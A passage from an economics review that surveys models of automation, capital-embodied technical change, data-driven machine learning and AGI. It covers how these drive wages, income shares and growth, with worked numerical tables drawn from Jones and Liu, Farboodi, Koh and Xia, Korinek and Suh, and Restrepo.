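Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, and Xiaojie Liu model improving machines in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their framework, technology advances as machines take on more tasks and get better at the tasks they already do. Both kinds of progress are in the machines, yet together they can produce balanced growth.

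Suppose a machine rents for r units of output a year. This price is roughly constant in the long run, because savers require a certain return. A machine task then costs r/ψK, and its share of total spending is that cost to the power 1 − σ. Adding up over all the automated tasks gives

capital share = β/Z, with Z = (ψK/r)^(1−σ)

if machines are equally productive at every task they do. Z is an index of machine productivity. With σ below 1 it rises as machines improve. At σ = 0.5, machines have to become four times as good to double it. The next table starts from a capital share of one third and uses σ = 0.5.

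| | β | Z | Capital share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 100 |
| Wider automation only | 0.6 | 1.5 | 40% | 127 |
| Machines 44% better only | 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% | 117 |
| Both | 0.6 | 1.8 | 33% | 156 |

The effects cancel out in the capital share but reinforce each other in the wage. All of the progress was in machines, but an economist who saw only the constant share and the rising wage might conclude that workers had become more productive.

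Since β can't exceed 1, Z can't rise forever if the share is to stay constant. Machines can still keep improving, because Z depends on an average across them. When machines differ, 1/Z is the average of (r/ψK(i))^(1−σ) over the automated tasks, and below σ = 1 the worst machines dominate it. Suppose half of the automated tasks have old, excellent machines that do a unit of work at a cost of 0.01, and the other half have new, mediocre ones that do it at a cost of 1. At σ = 0.5, Z is about 1.8. Making the old machines a hundred times better raises it only to about 2. If newly automated tasks keep starting with mediocre machines, Z can stay constant while every machine improves. The limiting shares derived earlier from the shape of ψK are an example of this.

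Research incentives help explain why automation and machine improvement would stay in step. In Jones and Liu's framework, firms can research how to automate another task or how to improve the machines in tasks already automated. An improvement that makes all machines 1% cheaper to use saves 0.33% of output when the capital share is 33%, and 0.40% when it is 40%. If automation outpaces machine improvement, the capital share rises, so the market for better machines grows, while the wage bill that further automation could save shrinks as a share of output. Research then shifts towards better machines, which raises Z and brings the capital share back down. If machine improvement outpaces automation, spending on machines shrinks and wages rise, which makes automation the better investment.

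Acemoglu and Restrepo's correction also works through research incentives, but it requires scientists to return to inventing new tasks for people, whereas here they only have to turn to improving existing machines. This correction relies on σ being below 1. If tasks were substitutes, better machines would raise spending on machines and attract still more research of the same kind, moving the capital share further from its old level.

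The framework also offers an explanation for why computers have had such a modest effect on growth. As Aghion and colleagues note, the fastest computer of 2016 did over 100 billion times as many operations per second as the Colossus machine of 1943, yet growth has not accelerated. In an economy with σ = 0.5, a capital share of one third, and 1% of output spent on computing tasks, infinitely good computers would raise the wage by about 3%. A hundredfold improvement would achieve nine tenths of that gain, and a further billionfold improvement would add only about 0.3% to the wage.

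Extending automation to another 1% of tasks does much more, relative to the effort. In the starting economy in the table above, it raises the wage by 2% even if the new machines are no better than the existing ones. On this view, computers have contributed to growth mainly by taking over more tasks, and further gains in their speed at any given task soon stopped making much difference.

Jones and Liu also apply the framework to the recent slowdown in productivity growth and fall in the labour share. A slowdown in machine improvement would produce both. In the table, wider automation without better machines raises the capital share to 40% and the wage by 27%, compared with a 33% capital share and a 56% wage increase when machines also improve. Faster automation could also explain the lower labour share, but it is harder to reconcile with slow growth unless the machines save very little money.

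### How special is the balance?

Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, ask what properties machines must have for automation to continue while income shares stay constant. They assume σ = 0 because they don't see how doing one task twice could physically make up for leaving another undone. In their model, machines improve at the same rate in every task, and people need the same amount of labour for every task. A task's difficulty is the amount of capital a machine needs to do it once.

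They find exact balance only if the number of tasks harder than a given level falls with that level according to a power law whose exponent is the capital share, α. If α is one third, for example, half as many tasks lie above a level that is eight times as hard. When machines become twice as good, the cutoff moves to tasks twice as hard, and the number of human tasks falls by 21%. Spending on machines per unit of output also falls by 21%, so the income shares don't change.

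Total output is then Cobb-Douglas in capital and labour, although the tasks can't be substituted for each other at all. As in Hubmer and Restrepo's case, the economy-wide elasticity is 1 because the cutoff moves. The pattern is the same as the earlier (1 − i)^μ with μ = 1/α, where the long-run capital share at σ = 0 was 1/μ.

In one of Drozd and colleagues' examples, the labour share stays flat when difficulty rises with the cube of a task's rank, but increases steadily when difficulty rises exponentially. In the exponential case, the next tasks are so much harder that better machines mostly make the tasks they already do cheaper.

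Exactly constant shares require very special conditions, but nearly constant shares are less special. Drozd and colleagues show that the exact pattern requires an infinite number of the easiest tasks, but cutting these off still gives nearly constant shares that get closer to constant over time. They also sketch how a power law might arise if new goods arrive at random, bringing new tasks with them, and machines improve at a constant rate in each task once it is in use. If a given good has a 2% chance of arriving each year and machines improve by 6% a year, the tasks follow a power law with an exponent of 2/6, the right one for a capital share of one third. Power laws are common in nature and in economic data, so this is at least plausible. But the sketch doesn't explain why the ratio of those two rates should stay the same for a century.

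The assumption that machines improve evenly matters just as much. Suppose workers earn 67 of every 100 spent on production, and a firm reorganises a tenth of their work so that machines can do it for almost nothing. Total cost falls to 93.3, of which workers get 60, so the labour share drops from 67% to 64%. Drozd and colleagues prove that such a change always lowers the labour share when σ is zero, as does progress that only improves machines at the next tasks to be automated. The labour share can avoid falling only if machines also get cheaper at the work they already do.

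They argue that progress is usually even in the long run, because tasks constantly go in and out of use, which spreads the gains. Information technology may be an exception. In their account, adding chips and software to a machine takes a fixed amount of extra work but makes it much easier to build machines for complicated tasks. It therefore helps most with tasks that people still do, which would explain a fall in the labour share since computers spread. Jones and Liu instead explain the fall by a slowdown in machine improvement as a whole. Checking whether the cost of long-automated work kept falling at its old rate could distinguish the two explanations.

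Ray and Mookherjee make a more pessimistic argument in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, and it doesn't depend on technical progress. In their model, people can keep adding to the machines they own but can't make copies of themselves, so labour becomes relatively scarce and expensive as capital accumulates. Firms then automate more tasks, and the labour share gradually goes to zero, although wages may rise forever. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the same accumulation protects the labour share, because having more capital doesn't by itself allow machines to do new tasks. Whether growing wealth helps workers keep their share thus depends partly on whether the remaining tasks aren't automated because existing machines cost too much to use or because no machine can do the work.

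## Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026): machines that learn from the tasks they do

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines improve at a task as they accumulate data from its being done, whereas in Jones and Liu's framework they improve because firms pay for research. People's work also produces data, so workers help to train the machines that may replace them. In April 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would record its US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes an internal memo telling staff that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

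### How data enters the model

The basic version has fixed amounts of capital and labour, and people have the same constant productivity in every task, set to 1 here. Machine productivity in task i is

ψK(i) = f(i) × D(i)^η

where D(i) is the initial stock of data about the task plus everything people and machines have produced of it since. Data never wears out. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1 and measures the returns to data. At η = 0.5, doubling a machine's productivity takes 4 times as much data. At η = 0.2, it takes 32 times as much.

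The factor f(i) measures how much machines gain from data about task i. It falls as i increases but stays above a positive minimum. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it is low for long tasks with rare feedback and for work that is hard to check.

They base the formula on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data. They also assume that productivity is the inverse of this error, perhaps raised to some power, which they admit is a substantial assumption. They assume cheaper computing and better algorithms help machines equally at every task, so only data changes which tasks machines are relatively good at.

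### Whether a lead in data grows or shrinks

Suppose machines do two tasks with the same f, η is 0.5, and one task has 16 times as much data as the other. Machines are then 4 times as productive at the data-rich task. As shown earlier, capital per task varies with ψK^(σ−1) and output with ψK^σ. Output is also new data, so it affects whether the lead lasts, as the next table shows.

| Data-rich task relative to data-poor task | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
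|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Capital | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Output, and so new data | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Lead in data | shrinks | shrinks | stays the same | grows |

At σ = 0.5, firms put more capital into the data-poor task, which helps it catch up. At σ = 1.5, they put twice as much into the data-rich task, but its lead still shrinks because extra data raises productivity less and less. At σ = 3, the extra capital outweighs these diminishing returns.

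In general, the ratio of new data is the ratio of existing data raised to the power ησ. The lead shrinks if ησ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold is

σ = 1/η

If f differs between the tasks, one of them can stay ahead forever. Below the threshold, the ratio of their data stocks tends to

D(i)/D(j) → (f(i)/f(j))^(σ/(1−ση))

If f is twice as high in task i as in another task, there is eventually 1.6 times as much data about task i at σ = 0.5, and 64 times as much at σ = 1.5. Farboodi and colleagues call this balanced data because the ratio settles at a fixed value, even if that value is large. They also state the result for σ = 1/η, but the exponent is undefined there, and the lead keeps growing if f differs at all.

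### When people keep some tasks for good

Suppose people do half of all tasks and η is 0.5. The same people produce the same amount every year, so data about their tasks grows in proportion to time. In machine tasks, more data raises output, which produces data faster, so the stock of data grows with the square of time. When the time since the start has increased a hundredfold, machines have become 10 times as productive at the human tasks and 100 times as productive at their own.

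The price of capital relative to labour, r/w, varies with machine productivity in the machine tasks raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The table shows how much r/w changes over the same period and how that changes the cost of using a machine instead of a person in a human task.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's price relative to the wage | × 0.01 | × 4.6 | × 10 | × 22 |
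| Machine's cost relative to a person's in a human task | × 0.001 | × 0.46 | × 1 | × 2.2 |

At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, machines keep getting cheaper relative to people, so people can't keep half of the tasks. The same argument applies to any other fraction, so machines do every task in the limit. At σ = 3, using a machine in a human task becomes more expensive relative to using a person, even though machines are 10 times better at it. Capital is so valuable in the data-rich tasks that firms keep it there.

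The earlier result that machines with some productivity at every task eventually do every task assumes that the pattern of machine productivity across tasks stays the same. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model, the pattern gets steeper over time when σ is above 1/η, which leaves people with a lasting comparative advantage.

Because η is below 1, the threshold is always above 1. Complementary tasks therefore lead to full automation, and the automated share never falls along the way. For σ of 1 or less, Farboodi and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on their formula, as long as machine productivity rises without limit as data grows.

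Partial automation requires both a high σ and tasks that differ from each other. If all tasks started out identical, none would have a lead that could grow. Farboodi and colleagues prove that some tasks stay human if, at every point beyond some threshold in the range, the average of f over all earlier tasks is more than σ/(σ − 1) times f at that point.

Suppose σ is 3, η is 0.5, and f falls evenly from 1.5 at the first task to 0.5 at the last. The average then has to exceed 1.5 times f(i), which it does from task 0.75 onwards. The automated share can never exceed 75% unless it starts higher, and if it starts at 90%, it cannot rise. In a simulation with η = 0.2 and σ = 5.5, the automated share falls, as firms move capital into the most data-rich tasks and give other tasks back to people.

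### Why complementarity holds down long-run wages

The cutoff task costs the same whether people or machines do it. With the price of output and human productivity both set to 1, this implies that, once machines do nearly everything,

wage = average machine productivity over all tasks / machine productivity at the cutoff task

where the average is of the same kind as in the formula for effective capital, with the exponent σ − 1. If machines become twice as productive at every task, the wage doesn't change. It is high only if machines are much worse at the cutoff task than elsewhere.

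Below the threshold, data stocks grow in balance, so this ratio settles at a constant and wages stop rising. The next table gives the long-run outcome when η is 0.5 and f is twice as high in the first half of tasks as in the second. Without machines, the wage would be 1.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity in the first half relative to the second | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |
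| Long-run wage | 1.5 | 2 | 6.25 |

The wage has no ceiling when people keep some tasks permanently. At σ = 3, if people keep half of the tasks, their wage rises by a factor of about 4.6 for every hundredfold increase in output. Owners of capital gain much more, so the labour share still goes to zero, as it does under full automation.

For given machine productivities, a low σ raises the wage when capital is plentiful, but data reverses this effect in the long run. When tasks are complements, the economy produces a lot of the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to improve at them. As machines improve, workers' tasks lose the scarcity that made them valuable.

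Stagnation here means that wages stop rising but are at least as high as they would be without machines. In Farboodi and colleagues' simulations with complementary tasks, wages rise at first and then level off.

### How quickly the human share shrinks

The speed is easiest to calculate if all tasks are identical and f is 1. Every task then costs the same whether people or machines do it, and the share that people do is

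1 − β = L/(L + D^η K)

With one unit of capital per worker and η = 0.5, people do 9% of tasks when D is 100 and 1% when D is 10,000. Since data eventually grows with the square of time, this hundredfold increase takes about ten times as long. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, for σ below 1/η, the human share in general eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. The elasticity σ isn't in the exponent, so it doesn't affect how fast the human share eventually falls.

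Farboodi, Koh and Xia conclude that automation is always slow in the long run, but its speed depends a great deal on η. Suppose the formula already holds when people do 10% of tasks after 50 years. Their share would fall to 1% after 500 years at η = 0.5, after 500,000 years at η = 0.2, and after only 89 years at η = 0.8. The paper's simulations use η = 0.2.

If there is a lot of data to begin with, each year's output adds little to it, and the automated share at first rises at a roughly constant speed. In one of their simulations, the rise slows only once machines do about 95% of tasks. Machines can already do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply.

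### When data about one task helps with another

In the model so far, data about a task is useful only for that task. But a language model trained on emails probably also gets better at writing advertising copy, though not at driving. Farboodi and colleagues therefore replace D(i) with effective data, a weighted sum of the data about all tasks. They call tasks connected if data about any task can help with any other, directly or through a chain of other tasks. If all tasks are connected, machines do every task in the limit, whatever the values of σ and η.

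With σ = 3 and η = 0.5, people could keep half of the tasks forever if data about machine tasks were useless in human tasks. Suppose instead that each unit of data about a machine task is worth 1% of a unit in a human task. Effective data about human tasks can then never fall below 1% of the data about machine tasks, so machines are at least a tenth as productive in human tasks as in machine tasks. With equal amounts of capital and labour, machines become the cheaper choice in human tasks by the time their productivity in machine tasks reaches 1,000. If the data were worth 25% of a unit, this would happen by the time that productivity reached 8.

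Connected tasks also cap wages at every σ, because machines can't fall arbitrarily far behind at the tasks people do. In the 1% example, the long-run wage is at most about 7 times what people would earn without machines. Wages can therefore rise without limit only if some tasks gain nothing from data about others, even indirectly.

The transition can still be long and uneven. Suppose a core of data-rich tasks, such as programming, shares data freely within itself but provides little to the rest of the economy. If the core contains half of all tasks and capital and labour are equal, machines enter the remaining tasks once their productivity there reaches

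(machine productivity in the core)^((σ−1)/σ)

At σ = 3, raising productivity in the core from 8 to 64 raises this threshold from 4 to 16. Better data-sharing within the core can therefore delay automation elsewhere, because capital becomes more valuable in the core. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, so a more productive core makes capital cheaper relative to labour and lowers the threshold.

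The evidence on how well AI systems transfer what they learn is mixed. Farboodi and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning models on one kind of task improved their performance on new data for that kind, but had less consistent effects on other kinds. Full automation requires only that spillovers exist, however, so weak transfer would delay it rather than prevent it.

### Data that firms have no reason to produce

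All firms in the model can use all data for free. A firm that does more of a data-poor task pays for the extra work, but other firms get most of the benefit from the resulting data. Markets therefore misallocate capital unless σ equals 1/η.

Farboodi and colleagues show this in a simplified economy with no workers and two groups of tasks that differ only in their initial data. They compare the market with a planner who maximises output over time. Below the threshold, the planner initially puts more capital into the data-poor group than the market does, which helps that group catch up sooner. If σ is below 1, the planner may later put less capital into that group than the market does, because the gap is already smaller. Above the threshold, the planner puts more capital into the data-rich group than the market does, which widens that group's lead.

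In a simulation with workers and σ = 0.5, the planner also automates faster than the market. The planner maximises total output regardless of who receives it, so this result is not an argument for speeding up automation for workers' sake.

### Letting capital grow

If the capital stock is fixed, growth slows over time. At η = 0.5, output eventually rises in proportion to time, so the growth rate is about 1% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. If households can save and build more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues prove this for identical tasks without spillovers, at any σ.

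More capital raises output, which produces more data. More data makes capital more productive, which again raises output and pays for more capital. Once machines do nearly everything and wear is small relative to investment, capital grows roughly in line with data, and output is proportional to D^(1+η). The time left until output becomes infinite is then

(1 + η)/(η × growth rate of output)

Starting from growth of 3% a year, that is 100 years at η = 0.5 and 200 years at η = 0.2. Strongly diminishing returns to data delay the explosion but don't prevent it, because data and capital keep raising each other.

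Complementarity doesn't prevent it either, because the set of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough that the remaining ones don't hold back output. Wages stay flat throughout. Unlike in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each unit of capital keeps getting more productive as data grows, so the return on capital keeps rising and the gains go to its owners.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result that wages stagnate when tasks are complements relies on f staying above a positive minimum, which means no task is arbitrarily resistant to data. If f fell to zero at the last task, machines would still take over ever more tasks, but each new cutoff task would be harder than the one before, and wages would keep rising. With f(i) = 1 − i, which Farboodi, Koh and Xia use in some of their simulations, and σ = 0.5, the wage is at least 3.5 when people do 10% of tasks and at least 28 when they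 do 1%. With f(i) = (1 − i)^4, people would also keep at least half of all income.

The assumption that people are equally productive at every task matters less. If they were up to five times better at some tasks than at others, the threshold would be the same and wages would still stagnate. The assumption that people never improve matters more. Suppose all tasks are identical and people get 1% better every year, while the capital stock stays fixed. Data eventually grows by 1% a year too, but at η = 0.5 this improves machines by only 0.5% a year, so people would slowly take back almost every task. This couldn't happen if capital were also growing, because the economy would then still be heading for an explosion.

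Farboodi and colleagues assume that data lasts forever because an AI system that has learned a task can always do it. This is plausible for welding a standard joint, but less so for preparing tax returns, where the rules change. If data gradually became useless and capital were fixed, the stock of data would eventually stop growing, and so would automation. With identical tasks, η = 0.5 and K = L = 1, people would keep 8% of tasks forever if a tenth of all data became useless each year, and 1% if a hundredth did.

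The model also assumes that all work leaves usable data. In practice, somebody has to record it, and machines may need a minimum amount before they can do a task at all. Farboodi and colleagues see this as a "cold start" problem, which AI companies can solve by paying lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data, or through better monitoring at work. But workers may not cooperate. In June, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had paused the programme after leaving sensitive data exposed. Employees had also protested against it, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). If workers could prevent such data from being collected, they might keep their tasks for longer than the model predicts.

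Finally, the model assumes a fixed list of tasks. Farboodi and colleagues sketch an extension in which new tasks appear, each without data of its own. People learn from far fewer examples than current AI systems, so they have an advantage at first, but their work produces data that machines can learn from, which later removes that advantage. If data from older tasks is useful enough for a new one, machines can do it almost from the start. New tasks therefore protect workers only if they arrive faster than machines can learn them from similar work.

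## Korinek and Suh (2024) and Restrepo (2025): machines able to do every task

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines improve at a task as data about it builds up. Korinek and Suh, and later Restrepo, instead link automation to computing power (compute). They study what people would earn as the economy approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people do.

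### Tasks ranked by the computation they need

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, the number of calculations a machine needs to do them. A task's complexity often differs from how hard it feels to people. Walking over rough ground, which people do without thinking, takes a computer a great many calculations, while adding two numbers takes one. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

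The tasks are so small that new jobs only recombine them. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots.

The automated share, β, rises at a rate that depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. In one version, tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. The share of tasks more complex than I is I^(−λ), so the share left to people shrinks but never reaches zero. If λ is 0.03, each tenfold rise in the complexity machines can handle removes 7% of the tasks people still do. If that level doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, the human share falls by about 1% a year. If it doubles every six months, as the compute behind leading AI systems did in the decade before the paper, the human share falls by about 4%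 a year.

In the other version, complexity has a maximum because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, so machines become able to do the last task on a definite date. In terms of the three endings described earlier, the set of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero if complexity has a long tail, and machines do everything if it is bounded.

### A race between automation and capital

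In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage exceeds the return on capital only while each machine task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. As β approaches 1, capital per machine task grows about as fast as the capital stock, while labour per human task grows as fast as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. If that share shrinks faster than capital grows, labour eventually stops being scarce and the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital.

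People's willingness to save limits how fast capital can grow. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital produces A = 0.5 units of output a year once machines do nearly everything, so capital earns at most 50% a year. Depreciation takes 10 percentage points of this, and savers need 4 points to save at all. Each percentage point of growth requires another 2 points of return, so capital can grow by (50 − 10 − 4)/2 = 18% a year in the long run.

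The next table gives the long-run growth of wages and the labour share for these values when saving responds to the return on capital.

| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | wages +1.4%, share 53% | wages +2%, share 40% | wages +4%, share 19% |
| 5% | wages +7%, share 33% | wages +10%, share 18% | wages +17%, share 0% |
| 12% | wages +17%, share 2% | wages +12%, share 0% | wages +8%, share 0% |
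| 20% | wage falls to A, share 0% | wage falls to A, share 0% | wage falls to A, share 0% |

In the top row, automation is slow enough for capital to keep up. Wages grow at the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, so they grow faster when σ is higher.

In the third row, capital growth limits wages when σ is 0.5 or 0.75. Wages then grow at (18% − 12%)/σ a year, so they grow more slowly when σ is higher. (Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labour share of one for this case, but their proof gives zero.) In the bottom row, σ makes no difference. It affects how fast wages grow, but not whether they collapse.

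The 18% threshold depends heavily on A. If a unit of capital produced only 0.2 units of output a year, capital could grow by just 3% a year, and wages would collapse if people lost more than 3% of their remaining tasks each year.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with σ = 0.5. At the start, machines do 61% of tasks and workers earn 66% of income. The two AGI scenarios use the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

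| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | People lose 1% of their remaining tasks a year | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages almost keep up |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before year 20; output growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
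| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, machines take over about two percentage points of tasks a year. That is 5% of the tasks people still do at the start, but 20% once people do only a tenth of all tasks. Automation at a steady pace therefore outpaces capital accumulation before every task is automated. The wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a fall of almost two thirds.

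The last few tasks have a large effect on wages. When machines do 90% of tasks, the wage is 0.5 if the capital stock hasn't grown since the start, but about 14 if capital has fully adjusted. At 99%, full adjustment would raise the wage above 1,100. At 100%, the wage is 0.5 regardless of how much capital there is.

In the fourth scenario, wages recover because capital keeps growing while automation slows. Korinek and Suh suggest that a long tail could also consist of tasks that machines can do but society reserves for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. A government could create such a tail by limiting automation. At σ = 0.5, wages grow fastest, by 18% a year, if people lose 9% of their remaining tasks each year. In a simulation where the government holds automation to this rate from year 14 of the baseline scenario, wages keep rising, but the labour share still tends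 to zero and output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

After the wage collapses to A, it can also rise again, because A can rise. Korinek and Suh show that if machines do enough of the research that raises A, wages can grow explosively along with output, even though people are no longer scarce.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) is a simulation tool anyone can run that uses a similar link between compute and automation. The compute used in the largest AI training run, adjusted for better algorithms, determines the share of tasks that are automated. Users choose how many tasks machines do at the start, how much compute full automation requires, and the "FLOP gap", which is the number of factors of ten in compute between the point where automation picks up and the point where it is complete.

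Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution spreads the tasks that machines can't do at the start evenly over the factors of ten between the starting level of computation and the level needed for full automation. Suppose machines can do 10% of tasks with a training run of 10^30 operations and all tasks with one of 10^36. A run of 10^33 operations is halfway between them in factors of ten, so machines can do half of the remaining 90%, or 55% of tasks in total.

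Compute grows at a given rate in Korinek and Suh's model, but in GATE it depends on investment. A planner divides output between consumption, chips, other capital, and research into better hardware and software. More automation raises output, which allows more investment in compute. Complex tasks also need more compute each time a machine does them, so people may keep doing a task for a while because running the machine is expensive.

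GATE allows only values of σ below 1. Users can assume that displaced workers move freely to the remaining human tasks or that they don't move at all, which changes how much those tasks limit output. The model forecasts output and investment but not wages. It also leaves out data and any effect of AI on general productivity.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies where the economy ends up if machines can do everything and compute becomes abundant. The list of tasks is large but finite. The output of task i is

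y(i) = L(i) + Q(i)/c(i)

where Q(i) is the compute at work on the task and c(i) is the amount of compute that replaces one worker, so 1/c(i) is the task productivity ψK(i). Total output can be almost any smooth function of the tasks, as long as it has diminishing returns to each one and doubles when all of them double. The CES aggregator is one example.

The model assumes that the compute requirement c(i) eventually becomes finite for every task and that total compute Q grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, because computers can control machines. Restrepo argues that it also covers work that seems to need a human touch. For instance, an AI therapist that matched the world's best and was available at any hour might need a huge amount of compute, but c(i) would still be finite, and few people would insist on a human instead.

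The assumption of a finite list also matters because it guarantees a hardest task, and therefore a maximum c(i). With Korinek and Suh's long tail, each task can also be done with a finite amount of computation, but there is always a harder one. People can then keep a positive share of income forever, which is impossible in Restrepo's model.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the quantity of the task or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit too. Likely examples are energy, food, science and national security. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the quantity of the task and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics might be supplementary.

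Under a CES aggregator, every task is a bottleneck at any finite σ. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of one task on a finite list puts a ceiling on total output. If σ is 1 or more, output can keep growing, but the demand formula y(i) = Y p(i)^(−σ) gives the value of one more unit of the task as

p(i) = (Y/y(i))^(1/σ)

If the amount of live music stays fixed while output rises a thousandfold, the price of music rises by a factor of 1,000 at σ = 1, 32 at σ = 2 and 2 at σ = 10. Each further thousandfold rise in output multiplies the price by the same factor again, so the price has no limit. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode about the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell suggests that tasks are supplementary when σ is above 1, but by this formula they would be supplementary only if σ were infinite.

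Supplementary work therefore requires a different production function, such as

Y = y₁ + y₁y₂/(y₁ + y₂)

If y₂ is fixed and y₁ grows without limit, the second term approaches y₂. One more unit of task 2 is then never worth more than one unit of output, however rich the economy becomes. If one unit of compute can produce one unit of output elsewhere and a unit of task 2 takes five units of compute, no firm will automate task 2.

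Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, describe a family of functions in which all tasks are supplementary. Output Y solves

∑ k(y(i)/Y) = 1

where k is an increasing function with diminishing returns and a finite slope at zero. The CES aggregator with σ above 1 also has this form, with k(x) proportional to x^((σ−1)/σ), but its slope at zero is infinite. The distinction therefore depends on how much people would pay for a task when there is hardly any of it relative to everything else. Present-day data can say little about that. Thompson and colleagues point out that with their functions, growth in any one task is enough for unlimited output, so unlimited growth would not require machines that can do everything.

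### Wages when compute is abundant

Machines eventually take over every bottleneck. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would keep rising as output grew, while the value of the compute needed to automate it would not, so automating it would eventually be worthwhile.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't require people to specialise completely in some tasks and machines in others. A large enough country makes every good itself even when it trades with a small one. If machines made all the bread and people all the wine, bread would become ever more plentiful while the amount of wine stayed fixed, so it would be worth using some machines to make wine.

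Once machines do some of every task, a worker in task i is worth exactly as much as c(i) units of compute. One can therefore add people and compute together. Because output doubles when all tasks double, it must be proportional to this combined total:

Y = v(Q + ∑ c(i)L(i))

where v is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People earn most in the task that saves the most compute. If c* is the highest c(i) among the tasks a worker can do, the wage is v × c*. With a CES aggregator, σ affects only v.

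An example with two tasks and the equal-weight CES formula illustrates how the economy reaches this point. A worker can do 1 unit of either task, and replacing that worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 9 units in task 2.

| Wage | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 units of compute per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 9 units | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 81 units | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
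| 891 units | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Firms first use compute for task 1, where replacing a person takes the least compute, and people move to task 2. The wage then rises as task 2 becomes scarce relative to task 1. Once the wage reaches the value of 9 units of compute, firms start to automate task 2 as well, and the wage stops rising. This happens sooner when σ is low, because scarcity then raises the value of task 2 more quickly. A high σ raises the final wage because firms can concentrate compute on task 1 and get more output from each unit.

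From then on, the labour share is 9/(9 + compute per worker) at every σ. It is 10% with 81 units of compute per worker and 1% with 891. It tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers do about 10^21. By these estimates, eight billion brains still do far more than all computers. But the long-run limit for computers might be 10^54, and people would then earn a negligible share of income.

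Supplementary work doesn't change this. If firms leave a task to people, the work must be worth less than the compute needed to replace them. Such work may offer steady jobs, but not wages that grow without limit.

Benzell thinks the labour share will probably fall to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI, but gives less than a 10% chance that it falls below 1%. This is compatible with Restrepo's result, which describes a limit and gives no date for reaching it.

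### Why total wages don't fall below their old level

Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before there was any compute. Suppose a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AGI and go back to the old methods. They produce 1% of the old economy's output, which equals 1% of its total wages because all of that output went to workers. The rest of the economy loses what they produced there, which equals 1% of total wages in the AGI economy. Competitive markets already maximise output, so the move can't raise it. Total wages in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as in the old one.

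In the two-task example, the wage never falls below the 0.5 that people earned without compute. But Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so the argument doesn't establish whether full automation would raise wages from their present level. They are right. In the same example, if only people could do task 2 and compute were abundant, the wage at σ = 0.5 would be close to 2, and automating task 2 would cut it to 1.1. The argument also applies only to the total, so some groups of workers can lose even compared with the old economy.

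The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy. Workers in the zone would have to bid against data-centre operators for it. Benzell gives the example of people going into a forest to make tools and finding that the AI has already used up the wood.

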